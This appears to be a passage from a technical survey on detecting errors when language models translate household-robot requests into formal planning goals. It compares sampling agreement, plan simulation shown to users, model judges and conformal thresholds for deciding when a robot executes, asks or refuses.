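The comparison can also treat different translations as equivalent. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement as a sign of correct code in Python, Java and SQL. Natural language inference models, the usual tool for grouping ordinary sentences, put most of the programs in one group even when they behaved differently, which made the score nearly useless. Asking a language model whether two programs would always produce the same output worked much better.

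Other work on code groups programs by their behaviour. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which analyses a program for whole classes of inputs at once, and *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compares outputs on a set of test inputs. Comparing outputs only approximates equivalence, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. A classical planning problem has a finite number of states, so an exact test can determine whether two goals are equivalent, though it is sometimes too slow.

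For a robot, the test must also keep object names fixed, because the lenient matching in *Planetarium* would group error B with the intended goal.

### Two requests, ten translations each

Suppose that the model translates the request about the books ten times. In one case it drops the condition on the red book three times, and in the other it chooses the white box every time:

| | Dropped condition | Wrong box |
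|---|---|---|
| Translations | 7 intended, 3 with error A | 10 with error B |
| Largest group | The intended goal | Error B |
| Uncertainty | 0.3 | 0 |
| If the system always executes the largest group | Right goal executed | Wrong goal executed |
| If the system asks when uncertainty is above 0.2 | Needless question | Wrong goal executed |

Taking the largest group of agreeing translations can produce a better translation, and it does in the first case. Comparing the uncertainty with a threshold is meant to show when to distrust the translation, but in this example it interrupts the user over a correct goal and lets the wrong one through.

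### What independent errors would look like

The argument for voting assumes that the translations err independently. Let *e* be the probability that a single translation of a given request is wrong. Suppose, as the worst case for the vote, that all wrong translations give the same wrong goal, and count a tie as a failure. With ten translations, the vote fails if at least five are wrong:

P(vote fails) = Σ C(10, *i*) × *e*^*i* × (1 − *e*)^(10 − *i*), summed over *i* = 5 to 10

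| Chance that one translation is wrong | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 60% | 83% |

If every request had a 5% chance of being mistranslated, voting would leave about one wrong goal in 16,000 requests. But when the wrong goal is the model's most likely answer, as in the last row, voting makes it even more likely to be chosen.

A 5% error rate over all requests doesn't mean a 5% chance on each. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 30 are always mistranslated, 100 are mistranslated 20% of the time, and the rest never are. A single translation would then be wrong for 50 requests on average, the same as before:

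| Per 1,000 requests (invented figures) | Wrong goals executed | Correct goals sent back |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 50 | 0 |
| Largest group of ten | 33 | 0 |
| Largest group of ten, executed only if all ten agree | 30 | 86 |

Voting removes most of the errors on the 100 unstable requests but none of the errors on the 30 stable ones. Requiring full agreement then catches only three more wrong goals and causes 86 needless interruptions.

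### Why the same mistake comes back

Ten samples from one model are drawn separately but from the same distribution, and for some requests nearly all of that distribution is wrong. One reason is training. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 reversed stacks of blocks, apparently almost every time, when the description ran from top to bottom, so most of ten samples would have been reversed too. Another reason is the prompt. If its worked example always uses the second box in the list, that may influence all ten translations. A third reason is ambiguity, because a model that takes "the box" to mean the white box once will probably do so again.

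Wang and colleagues measured how often consistent translations are wrong in signal temporal logic. GPT-5.2, with 20 examples in its prompt, got 48% of the formulas wrong. When repeated translations were inconsistent, 77.8% were wrong, but when they were consistent, 37.5% were still wrong. These figures imply that about a quarter of the translations were inconsistent, and that flagging inconsistent translations would miss roughly 60% of the wrong ones and flag roughly 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, a planning system with 5% wrong goals would execute about 30 of the 50 wrong goals in every 1,000 requests and send back about 100 correct ones.

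Those rates may not carry over to PDDL. The error rate was far higher than for planning goals, and the benchmark may have caused some of the consistent errors, since it pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas and no translator could match both.

### Changing the prompt

If a model makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same prompt, varying the prompt might expose the mistake. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give an example from temporal logic. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can mean that c must follow when both are false, or when at least one is. Their tool adds similar solved examples to the prompt. The model produced the "both" formula until the prompt included a nearly identical example, when it produced the "at least one" formula instead. Changing the answer in that example changed the model's translation in the same way.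 Sampling with only one of these prompts could easily miss the other meaning.

However, some prompts produce less accurate translations than others. Balyo and colleagues found that including the full problem file lowered accuracy when the file was large, and that asking for simple goals raised it. Translations from a weaker prompt add disagreement that reveals little about the request.

Another option is to ask the model explicitly for different translations. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, did this with safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. With ordinary sampling, 31% of 64 rules had translations that were not all equivalent. On a larger set that included altered versions of those rules, a prompt asking for ten distinct formalisations raised this to 86%, though some of the increase may be because the larger set came without background information. A prompt like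 this could produce the blue box as an alternative, which would allow a distinguishing question, but the size of a group of equivalent translations would no longer show how probable their meaning is under the model.

### Rewording the request

Andresel and colleagues also tested small sets of reworded requirements with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. In one set, the formula should require a delivery to follow every message:

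| Wording | Model alone | With retrieved examples and syntax control |
|---|---|---|
| Every message is eventually delivered. | Wrong: there is always another delivery to come | Right |
| No message is left undelivered. | Wrong in another way | Wrong: "delivered" holds at all times |
| Every message will sooner or later be delivered. | Wrong: there is always another delivery to come | Right |

Two of the three formulas agree in each column, so the uncertainty is 0.33 in both, but the majority is wrong in one column and right in the other. Three sentences are too few to estimate any rate, but they show that a mistake can remain after rewording and that rewording can introduce one.

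For error B, rewording adds no information about which box the user means. If a model does the rewording, it may replace "the box" with "the white box" and pass the mistake on to every translation. Shuffling the list of objects in the prompt might work better, because if the translating model picks whichever box comes first, its translations would split between the two boxes. None of these studies tested shuffling.

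### Mixing models

Models with different training still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions and found that models often agree even when both are wrong. One pair of models with no publicly known connection chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so mixing models may help less as translators improve.

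*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, although some of that agreement is to be expected with so few options. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

The same study's results are more encouraging for detecting errors. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the vote was wrong on 15.7%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had the correct answer and disagreed with the majority. A system could ask whenever the models disagree, but with 15 models it would probably ask about many correct answers too.

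Language models' errors overlap similarly in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from the events rather than from similarities between the models, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

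For PDDL, the six models that Balyo and colleagues tested wrote goals for inexpressible requests 18 times in total. The published counts don't show how many of these errors were on the same requests. If the errors overlapped as much as the counts allow, all six models were wrong on two requests and five were wrong on a third. A vote on whether to write a goal at all would then have corrected only the one remaining error. If the errors fell on 18 different requests, a vote would have corrected all of them. Anyone choosing models to combine could use the measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

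### Choosing a better translation

*Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to mathematics early on. Each model translated a problem ten times into Isabelle, a formal language for proofs. Automated provers grouped equivalent statements, and each statement's score was the share of translations in its group. A second score measured how similar each statement was to the original problem after the model translated it back into English.

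The table shows how often the top-ranked translation by GPT-4 was correct on two sets of problems:

| How the system chose | MATH (400 problems) | miniF2F (488 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranked its own translations | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Similarity of the back-translation | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Size of the equivalent group | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Both scores combined | 45.3% | 43.6% |

One of their examples shows why grouping helped. Asked to formalise the product of 0.666… and 6, GPT-4 wrote the recurring decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. The two wrong translations differed from each other, so the correct group was the largest. Translations that name the wrong box are less likely to differ in this way when there are only two wrong boxes to choose from.

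The back-translation score was used partly to fix an issue specific to mathematics. A prover treats the correct statement as equivalent to "4 = 4" because both are true, even though "4 = 4" is unrelated to the original math problem. Planning goals don't have this issue, because two goals satisfied by the same reachable states require the same result.

The accuracy figures are now out of date, and a translator that already gets about 95% of planning goals right leaves much less room for such gains. The experiment also returned a translation every time, so it doesn't show how well either score would work for deciding when to stop instead of returning one.

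Newer results show that the largest group can be a poor choice when translations disagree. Acar and Goldweber tested 64 cloud rules, and for 20 of them the translations formed more than one group. The largest group matched an expert's formula in 8 of these 20, was too strict in 7, and was too weak in 5. One rule required logging for all "methods" of a service. Four of its ten translations also accepted a service with no methods, while three correctly required at least one. Taking the largest group gave the wrong formula, but the uncertainty of 0.6 would have been a clear warning.

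Acar and Goldweber instead order the candidates by strength, where a stronger formula implies a weaker one. A language model judges, one step at a time, how far the system can weaken a formula before it no longer guarantees what the rule requires. This method matched the expert in 18 of the 20 cases and was too strict in the other two. On a larger set, however, every candidate was too weak for ten of the rules, so no method of choosing among them could have worked.

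For planning goals, part of this idea works without a model's judgement. Any state that satisfies the intended goal also satisfies error A, so a system with only these two candidates can execute the stronger goal and satisfy both. However, this would also keep unwanted additions. If the user wants only book-b put away and one candidate adds book-a, the system would move both. With error B, no plan can satisfy both candidates, so the system has to ask the user.

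A system can also improve its candidates while the model is still writing them. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) score unfinished outputs, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. They tested this method on four tasks, including goal inference, and small models using it outperformed models more than eight times as large. But copies share the same beginning, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a correct translation than agreement among separate translations.

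### Deciding when to distrust a translation

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well agreement separates right from wrong, again as an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Formal language | Translator | Samples compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal temporal logic | GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0.66 |
| SpaTiaL, a logic for space and time | Fine-tuned LLaMA | 5 | 0.87 |
| Python | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | 11 | 0.83–0.87 |

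The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues. The third comes from Bouchard and colleagues, who measured agreement as the share of ten samples equivalent to the model's first answer. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.71 for logical formulas written by DeepSeek v3. However, that figure measures how well agreement predicts whether the formula's result matches the model's own answer in words, which may also be wrong.

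None of these studies covers PDDL goals. Measuring how well agreement detects a good translator's errors would also take a large test, because there are so few of them. Wang and colleagues tried a translator with an error rate of about 2%, and it made too few errors to estimate an AUC. Balyo and colleagues' six models made three to five well-formed errors each, which would also be too few.

Knowing where the translations disagree can also help. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a temporal formula step by step and samples several responses at each step. If no response is frequent enough, the system can ask the user about that part of the formula. In the books example, it could ask only about the box.

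Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes produces the right goal. If 5% of its translations name the blue box, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten translations will name it, and a 92% chance with fifty. By far the largest group would still name the white box, so the system would have to ask a question on the basis of one or two dissenting translations. With a threshold that low, an occasional mistranslation of an easy request would also trigger a question. If the model never names the blue box, the system needs another source for that alternative, such as the rules for adding rival goals in the previous section.

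## Showing the plan or its simulated outcome

Showing the user what the robot would do can expose errors that the model makes every time, because it requires only one translation. For example, if all ten translations wrongly name the white box, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, but a picture of the books in the white box does. The user also only has to judge a result, not interpret a specification.

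### From the goal to a picture

The check has four steps:

1. A planner searches for a plan that achieves the translated goal.
2. A validator confirms the plan.
3. A simulator applies the plan's actions one by one, beginning with the starting state.
4. The system shows the user the result, and the robot begins only if the user accepts it.

VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL, checks only whether a plan reaches the goal as written. If someone supplies the intended goal, VAL can check the plan against that too. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024) used it this way to score plans against reference constraints. A household robot has no reference version of the request, so the user has to look at the plan or its simulated outcome and compare it with what they meant.

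*Planimation* (2020) describes a tool that animates PDDL plans to help people notice when a file doesn't model what they intended. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) gives lay users a picture of the starting state, a sentence for each action and, optionally, an animation.

A picture of the final state is quickest to check, but it doesn't show how the robot got there. For the request "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4.", the picture looks the same whether Book4 stayed put or the robot moved it away and back. The list of actions or an animation would show the difference. A plain PDDL goal can't forbid moving Book4 and then returning it, so showing the actions can catch a problem that no check of the goal alone would find.

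More detail can also cause more false alarms. For example, a user who asked the robot to keep the red book on the table may stop a correct plan when they see the robot pick up the book.

### When the outcome hides the error

The final state always satisfies the translated goal, so even an attentive user can see an error there only if the state violates the intended goal. In terms of the sets *G* (the translated goal) and *G\** (what the user would be happy with), the picture of a final state *s* hides the error whenever

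*s* ∈ *G* ∩ *G\**

How often this happens depends on the error:

| Error | What the simulation shows | Is the error visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object (error B) | Both books in the white box | Yes |
| Added condition | A book in the box that the user wanted left alone | Yes |
| Dropped condition (error A) | The red book on the table or in a box | Depends on the plan |
| Wrong scope | Nothing moves | No |

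The picture shows the boxes' colours, so the user can see error B at once, even if the PDDL file calls the boxes box-1 and box-2. In the last row, the request is to keep book-a and book-b out of the white box, but the goal allows one of them in. Both books start on the table, so this goal is already true and the plan has no steps. The user sees both books outside the white box, as requested, so the picture does not reveal the error.

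With error A, the planner's tie-break determines which of three places the red book ends up in. The robot can also deal with book-b before, between or after the other two books, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 shortest plans, and three of them leave the red book on the table. If the planner picked one at random, the simulation would reveal the error two times out of three. But planners usually break ties by a fixed rule, such as the order in which they generate actions. If that rule selects a plan that leaves the red book on the table, repeating the simulation will never reveal the error.

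### When a hidden error does harm

If the robot executes exactly the plan shown, once and from the same starting state, the user gets the result they approved. A wrong goal still counts toward the executed-error rate, even though it does no harm in this case.

Problems can arise when the system treats approval of the plan as approval of the goal. If somebody moves book-b while the robot is working and the system makes a new plan from the translated goal, the new plan may put the red book in a box, although the approved plan left it on the table. The same can happen if the user saves the goal as a routine and runs it a week later, when the books are somewhere else.

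Favier, La and colleagues demonstrated *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* at the ICAPS 2025 planning conference. The user types a constraint, and language models split it into simpler ones and write them in PDDL 3.0. A different language model translates the result back into English for the user to check. A planner then finds a plan, and the user watches a simulation of it and revises the constraints. Constraints stay in a list where the user can switch them on and off, so one that looked right in the first simulation can also affect later plans. The demonstration did not include a user study or error rates.

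*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes a safer way to replan. Its system, Polaris, turns the effects of each planned action into small goals. If something has moved, the robot replans only for the effect that was disturbed. If the translation had dropped "red-book is on the table" (error A) but the plan happened to achieve it anyway, Polaris would still make it one of these small goals.

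### Making the error show

One remedy is to simulate the goal from several starting states. Here are three for error A:

| Where the red book starts | Length of the shortest plan | Where the red book ends | Is the error visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On book-a | 6 steps | On the table or in either box | Depends on the tie-break |
| On the table, by itself | 4 steps | On the table | No |
| In the white box | 4 steps | In the white box | Yes |

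Showing outcomes from several starting states makes most sense for a goal the user wants to keep, since the robot may later encounter those states. However, the user has to judge every outcome, and somebody has to choose starting states that are possible and informative.

Another remedy is to show plans that end as differently as possible. After finding a plan, the system can exclude its final state and search for another plan of the same length. For error A, the nine shortest plans have three different final states, and the red book is on the table in only one of them. Any two of these states therefore include at least one with the red book in a box. For the intended goal, there is only one final state, so the user sees only one picture.

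This search resembles the one for a distinguishing question but doesn't need a rival goal, so it would expose error A even if every translation had dropped the condition. The limit on plan length is essential in a house with more objects, because without it the planner could produce a different ending by moving an unrelated cup.

The system can also report changes that the goal doesn't require. It compares the starting state with the final state and lists every object that the plan moves but the goal doesn't mention. For error A, the report would say:

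> red-book moves from book-a to the table. The goal does not require it to stay there.

This works even when the plan happens to put the red book in the right place. It is also much shorter than a list of everything the goal leaves open, because most of the 200 objects in a house don't move. But robots often have to move things out of the way, so some of these reports would be unnecessary. The report also omits the red book if it starts on the table by itself, because it doesn't move.

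Such a report needs to separate goals that the plan must satisfy from those that the sample plan happens to satisfy, and the formal model in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* already makes this distinction. For PDDL, the system would also have to generate conditions that the user might care about, such as the red book staying on the table.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends building interfaces around what the user expects of a task, because raw logs of an agent's actions don't ensure effective oversight. For the robot, the interface could display the instruction "keep the red one on the table" alongside what happens to the red book. None of the user studies below tested these remedies on mistranslated goals.

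### What the simulation leaves out

If a simulator uses the same PDDL domain as the planner, it repeats any mistakes in that domain. Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, deleted a random precondition or effect from the actions in 15 planning domains. On average, the planner failed to find a plan in only 14% of cases. With three deletions, it failed in about 30%. Some of the plans it found may have been correct, but a plan often exists even when the domain is incomplete.

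If the domain has no facts about lids, the planner lets the robot put books into a closed box, and a simulation based on the same domain shows them inside. The simulation can miss side effects for the same reason. If the planning model omits a pair of glasses at the bottom of the box, neither the final state nor the report of changes will show that the books crushed them.

De Pellegrin and Petrick explain in *Planning Domain Simulation* that PDSim, the visualisation system in the ICAPS demonstration, can work from a PDDL description. An animation sometimes has to show more detail than the PDDL facts contain. For the "in or on" predicate mentioned earlier, the animation has to show the mug either inside the cupboard or on top of it, so a user who sees the mug inside may approve a plan that leaves it on top.

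A physics simulation can reveal effects that nobody wrote into the domain. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built one for a two-armed robot that works at a table. It can show, for example, whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin falls in or drops off the side. The simulation still needs an accurate model of the scene, including the glasses.

Users can also help find errors in the domain model. Guan and colleagues point out that people may not be aware of a constraint until they see the final plan. They also suggest letting users propose their own plan. A validator then finds the first step whose preconditions are unmet according to the domain model, which points to an action that may be modelled wrongly.

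Long plans are harder to review, however good the model is. The system can group the steps or show only the final state, but the user may then miss a problem partway through the plan.

### What people notice in a plan

The study of Polaris is the closest controlled test with PDDL. Users chose goal conditions from menus, and the planner Fast Downward worked out the actions. The 32 participants had to get a robot to bring them dirty dishes and put the clean ones in a cupboard. Seventeen could inspect the plan step by step on a map before execution, and 15 could not.

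People who could see the plan wrote programs that would have left less work for a human (p = 0.017), but only slightly more of them produced correct or nearly correct programs (8 of 17, compared with 6 of 15 without the display). How people used the display seems to matter more. Eight people used it to check or fix their work, and their programs could achieve 3.6 of the 4 objectives on average, compared with 0.75 for the four who didn't open it or didn't look through the plan. This doesn't prove that looking helped, because participants who knew more about robots also did better.

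Two other participants relied heavily on the display but couldn't fix their goals. They may still have noticed that something was wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often people miss errors. Its participants also wrote their own goals, whereas a robot's user would be checking a translation.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports numbers that are closer to a miss rate, although GPT-3.5 wrote the plans directly in plain English, without a PDDL goal. In the experiment, 248 people supervised an assistant in six everyday tasks. The table covers the 127 who could not edit the plans, and its last column covers only the 63 of them who also could not intervene during execution.

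| Task | Quality of the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Alarm | Good | 95% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Good | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Overall, participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. By this measure, reading the plan didn't help them tell the two apart. Some of that trust was reasonable, because flawed plans often still produced the right result. But the currency plan always failed, and 84% of participants still trusted it.

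That plan put both transactions into a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it made only one of them. After this execution in a simulated environment, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the execution. The published rates imply that 58 of the 127 participants distrusted it, while only 20 had distrusted the plan. If trust is counted as acceptance, the miss rate fell from 84% to 54%.

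This supports showing the outcome as well as the plan, but the evidence comes from one task with an unusual error, and 54% of participants still missed it. If people missed wrong planning goals at the same rate, 27 of 50 would get through. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. At least six in ten of the participants who got a wrong result and couldn't intervene still trusted the execution.

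Another 121 participants could edit the plans. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan, but the average quality of the three good plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration. A robot's user may therefore be better off saying what is wrong with the outcome than editing the steps.

Schroder and colleagues tested three versions of their robot interface on 35 people. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let users inspect and edit every step. Participants felt more in control and found the robot more transparent when they could edit the plan than when it was hidden. They also reported a higher task load than when they could only view the main steps, and task success did not differ significantly. All three versions included the physics simulation, so the experiment can't show how much the simulation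 itself helped. On average, people ran the simulation four to eight times for a task such as clearing a table.

The user study in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* also involved repeated planning. Over about 14 minutes, 131 people chose activities for a family's afternoon from 19 conflicting goals and saw a sample plan for each workable selection. They asked the system about conflicts, either in their own words or through templates. The two groups scored 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27, which was not a significant difference. The goal translator was off, so participants had no mistranslated goals to notice. The study measures how well people choose among correct goals in a single planning task.

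Better displays may also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned interface, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who supervised a programming agent were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran only generic checks. Watching an animation until the books are in the box is also a generic check, but the user has to look at the red book to catch error A.

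### Letting a model judge the plan

A model could spare the user this work by comparing the plan with the request. Burns and colleagues used this approach for a task in which ships clear debris from a waterway. GPT-4 translated remarks about the plan, such as "Don't remove any underwater debris", into PDDL 3.0 constraints. The system then altered the constraints at random, made a plan for each variant, and used a small neural network to score how well each plan fitted the user's words. It kept the best-scoring variants and repeated the process up to three times.

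The share of remarks that led to a correct plan rose from 32% to 48% of 277. But the search also replaced some correct plans with wrong ones:

| | Correct plan after the search | Wrong plan after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan from the first translation | 56 | 34 |
| Wrong plan from the first translation | 76 | 111 |

The neural network was 75% accurate on data where guessing would be 50% accurate. For remarks asking to remove all underwater debris, it accepted every wrong plan. For remarks asking that all vessels end up at the ship dock, the search reduced correct plans from 28 to 3 out of 30. With a translator that is already right 95% of the time, such a search could easily make the results worse overall.

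Even with a more accurate judge, the search would keep wrong constraints that happen to produce an acceptable plan, because it keeps any constraint whose plan looks right. Burns and colleagues scored the plans, not the constraints, so fewer than 48% of the final constraints may have been correct.

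## Combining the checks into a rule for executing, asking or refusing

The automatic checks produce scores and warnings, but a robot has to either carry out a goal or not. A system needs a threshold to execute the less suspicious goals and stop the rest. If its designers pick the threshold by feel, they won't know the executed-error rate. Wang and colleagues set it from past cases with known answers, so that the executed-error rate stays, on average, within a limit chosen in advance, called the risk budget.

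They tested this on three temporal logics, not on PDDL. The numbers they measured may not hold for PDDL, but the method carries over because it needs only a suspicion score for each translation and a test of whether two formulas are equivalent.

### Two scores and their average

The first score comes from a back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula into English, and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the request, rating the logical structure, the temporal operators, the time limits and the overall meaning from 0 to 100. The score is 1 minus the average rating as a fraction of 100, and an invalid formula gets 1.

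In one example, GPT-5.2 applied a time interval to a whole rule instead of only its second half. The judge's ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68 gave a score of 0.32, and the system withheld the formula.

The second score measures disagreement among five translations, as one minus the largest group's share. The final score is the average of the two.

Suppose all five translations contain error A, which leaves out the red book. The sampling score is 0. If the judge notices the omission and the back-translation score is 0.4, averaging the two scores halves the warning to 0.2. With error B, both scores would probably be close to 0, so the average would give no warning.

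### Choosing the threshold

The system needs calibration cases, which are requests with both the translated goal and the goal the user intended. Let *n* be the number of cases, *α* the risk budget and *N*(*τ*) the number of wrong goals that score at or below a threshold *τ*. The rule picks the largest threshold for which

(*N*(*τ*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The extra 1 in each half of the fraction allows for the new request, whose goal may also be wrong. With 199 cases and a budget of 5%, (*N* + 1) / 200 can be at most 0.05, so the threshold may let through at most nine wrong goals. Here is an invented example in which 40 of the 199 goals are wrong:

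| Threshold | Correct goals accepted (of 159) | Wrong goals accepted (of 40) | (*N* + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 118 | 6 | 3.5% |
| 0.22 | 131 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 0.23 | 131 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 159 | 40 | 20.5% |

The rule gives a value of 0.22, at which the system would have executed 140 of the 199 goals. It would also have executed error A, which has a score of 0.2.

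This applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that works with any score, good or bad. It assumes that the calibration requests and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. The bound follows from ranking the wrong goals among all 200 requests, the 199 old ones and the new one, by score. If the new goal is wrong and the system accepts it, it must be among the ten wrong goals with the lowest scores. Otherwise, at least ten wrong calibration goals would also be below the threshold, and the rule allows only nine. Each of the 200 requests is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new goal is wrong and accepted is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

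The 5% executed-error rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so a system with an unlucky set can have a higher one. It also applies to only one attempt per request. If the system retranslates a rejected request until something passes, a wrong goal is more likely to get through, and three attempts could triple the rate to 15%. Calibrating the whole retry loop avoids this.

### Small budgets need many cases

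| Budget | Smallest usable calibration set | Wrong goals allowed among 199 cases | Wrong goals allowed among 999 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9 | 49 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 999 | The system refuses everything | 0 |

A budget of 5% would hardly restrict anything for planning goals, because current models already get only about 3% to 6% of goals wrong on the requests that Balyo and colleagues collected. A useful budget has to be lower, perhaps 1%. In a set of 199 cases, about ten goals would be wrong, and with a 1% budget the threshold could let through only one of them.

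Now suppose that two of the ten errors are like error B and have the lowest possible score. Any threshold that accepts any goals accepts both of them, and (2 + 1) / 200 is 1.5%, which is over the budget, so the rule refuses every request. This is correct, because the score can't separate those errors from good goals, but the robot is useless until someone finds a better score or allows a larger budget.

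### What a better score is worth

Wang and colleagues compare scores without choosing a threshold using AUROC (called AUC in the previous sections), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Score | Signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 | SpaTiaL, fine-tuned LLaMA | Linear temporal logic, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.655 | 0.867 | 0.606 |
| Back-translation | 0.634 | 0.871 | 0.693 |
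| A model judges the formula directly | 0.630 | 0.892 | 0.651 |
| Average of three judge-based scores | 0.656 | 0.915 | 0.674 |
| Average of sampling and back-translation | 0.706 | 0.920 | 0.712 |

The average of the sampling and back-translation scores is best in all three logics, but no single score is. Results differ more between logics than between scores, so a score's ranking on one language is weak evidence of how well it would do on PDDL.

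A better score allows the system to accept more requests within the same budget. Suppose that 20% of goals are wrong and the budget is 5%. With a perfect score, the system can accept the 80% that are right and another 5% that are wrong, for a total of 85%. With an uninformative score, it accepts goals at random, so one in five accepted goals is wrong and it can accept only 25%. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong goals and *α* is the budget, the limit is min(1, 1 − *p* + *α*) for a perfect score and *α*/*p* for an uninformative one.

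With a perfect score, the rule still accepts as many goals as the budget allows, even if the last 5% are all wrong. Whoever sets the budget should therefore expect the error rate to match it, rather than treat it as a worst case.

The acceptance rates at a budget of 10% show what the scores achieved in practice:

| Score | Accepted, signal temporal logic | Accepted, SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0% | 85.7% |
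| Back-translation | 28.0% | 74.8% |
| Average of the two | 34.7% | 88.9% |

Sampling has a slightly higher AUC than back-translation on signal temporal logic, but it accepts no translations. With five samples, every unanimous translation has a score of 0, so the system has to accept all of them or none. Based on the published figures, about 161 of the 600 calibration formulas were unanimous and wrong. Averaging the two scores avoids most of this problem because back-translation scores vary more finely.

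GPT-5.2 got 48% of these formulas wrong, so the acceptance rate at this budget could range from 21% with an uninformative score to 62% with a perfect one. With the average score, the acceptance rate is about a third of the way up that range. On SpaTiaL, where about 15% of the formulas were wrong, the range is 67% to 95%, and the average score's acceptance rate is about four-fifths of the way up.

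The share of wrong formulas among those accepted can be much higher than the budget, which is a share of all requests. If the system accepts 34.7% of requests and uses up its budget of 10%, 29% of the formulas it accepts are wrong. A user who sees only what the robot does would experience this 29% error rate.

### Did the budget hold?

The researchers split their data at random 100 times, with 200 calibration cases and 150 test cases per difficulty level. The table shows the average share of test requests with a wrong formula that the system accepted, for signal temporal logic:

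| Propositions in the formula | Without selection | Budget 5% | Budget 10% | Budget 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two | 42.3% | Accepts nothing | 6.9% | 19.0% |
| Three | 43.4% | 4.6% | 9.7% | 19.2% |
| Four or more | 55.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 18.4% |

The usual conformal rule, tested for comparison, sets a threshold that aims to include the right answer 95% of the time, which is different from keeping wrong answers out. At this nominal error level of 5%, it let through wrong formulas for 35% to 49% of requests.

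Then they tested what happens when the requests are not exchangeable, by calibrating on one difficulty level and testing on another. With a budget of 10%, the executed-error rate rose to between 10.9% and 15.1%. They added a filter that represents each request as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and measures its distance from the most similar reference requests. The filter rejects a request before translation if it is farther from its nearest reference requests than about 95% of the calibration requests are from theirs. This lowered the error rate in five of the six mismatched settings and brought four of them back within the budget, but in two settings the filter rejected 32% and 40% of the requests.

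A household robot would also face new versions of the language model, which make different errors, and new domains, which bring different requests. *ConformalNL2LTL* points out that even a new user can break the assumption, if they mean something different by the same ambiguous words. If the calibration requests came from someone who keeps books in the white box, error B would count as correct during calibration. A filter that checks only the wording can't detect that the next user prefers the blue box.

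### Asking when several options remain

The rule above separates goals to execute from goals to stop. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an earlier method that decides when a robot should ask. A language model suggests up to four next steps in plain words. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" and records the probability the model assigns to each option. The robot keeps every option above a threshold. If one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks the user to choose.

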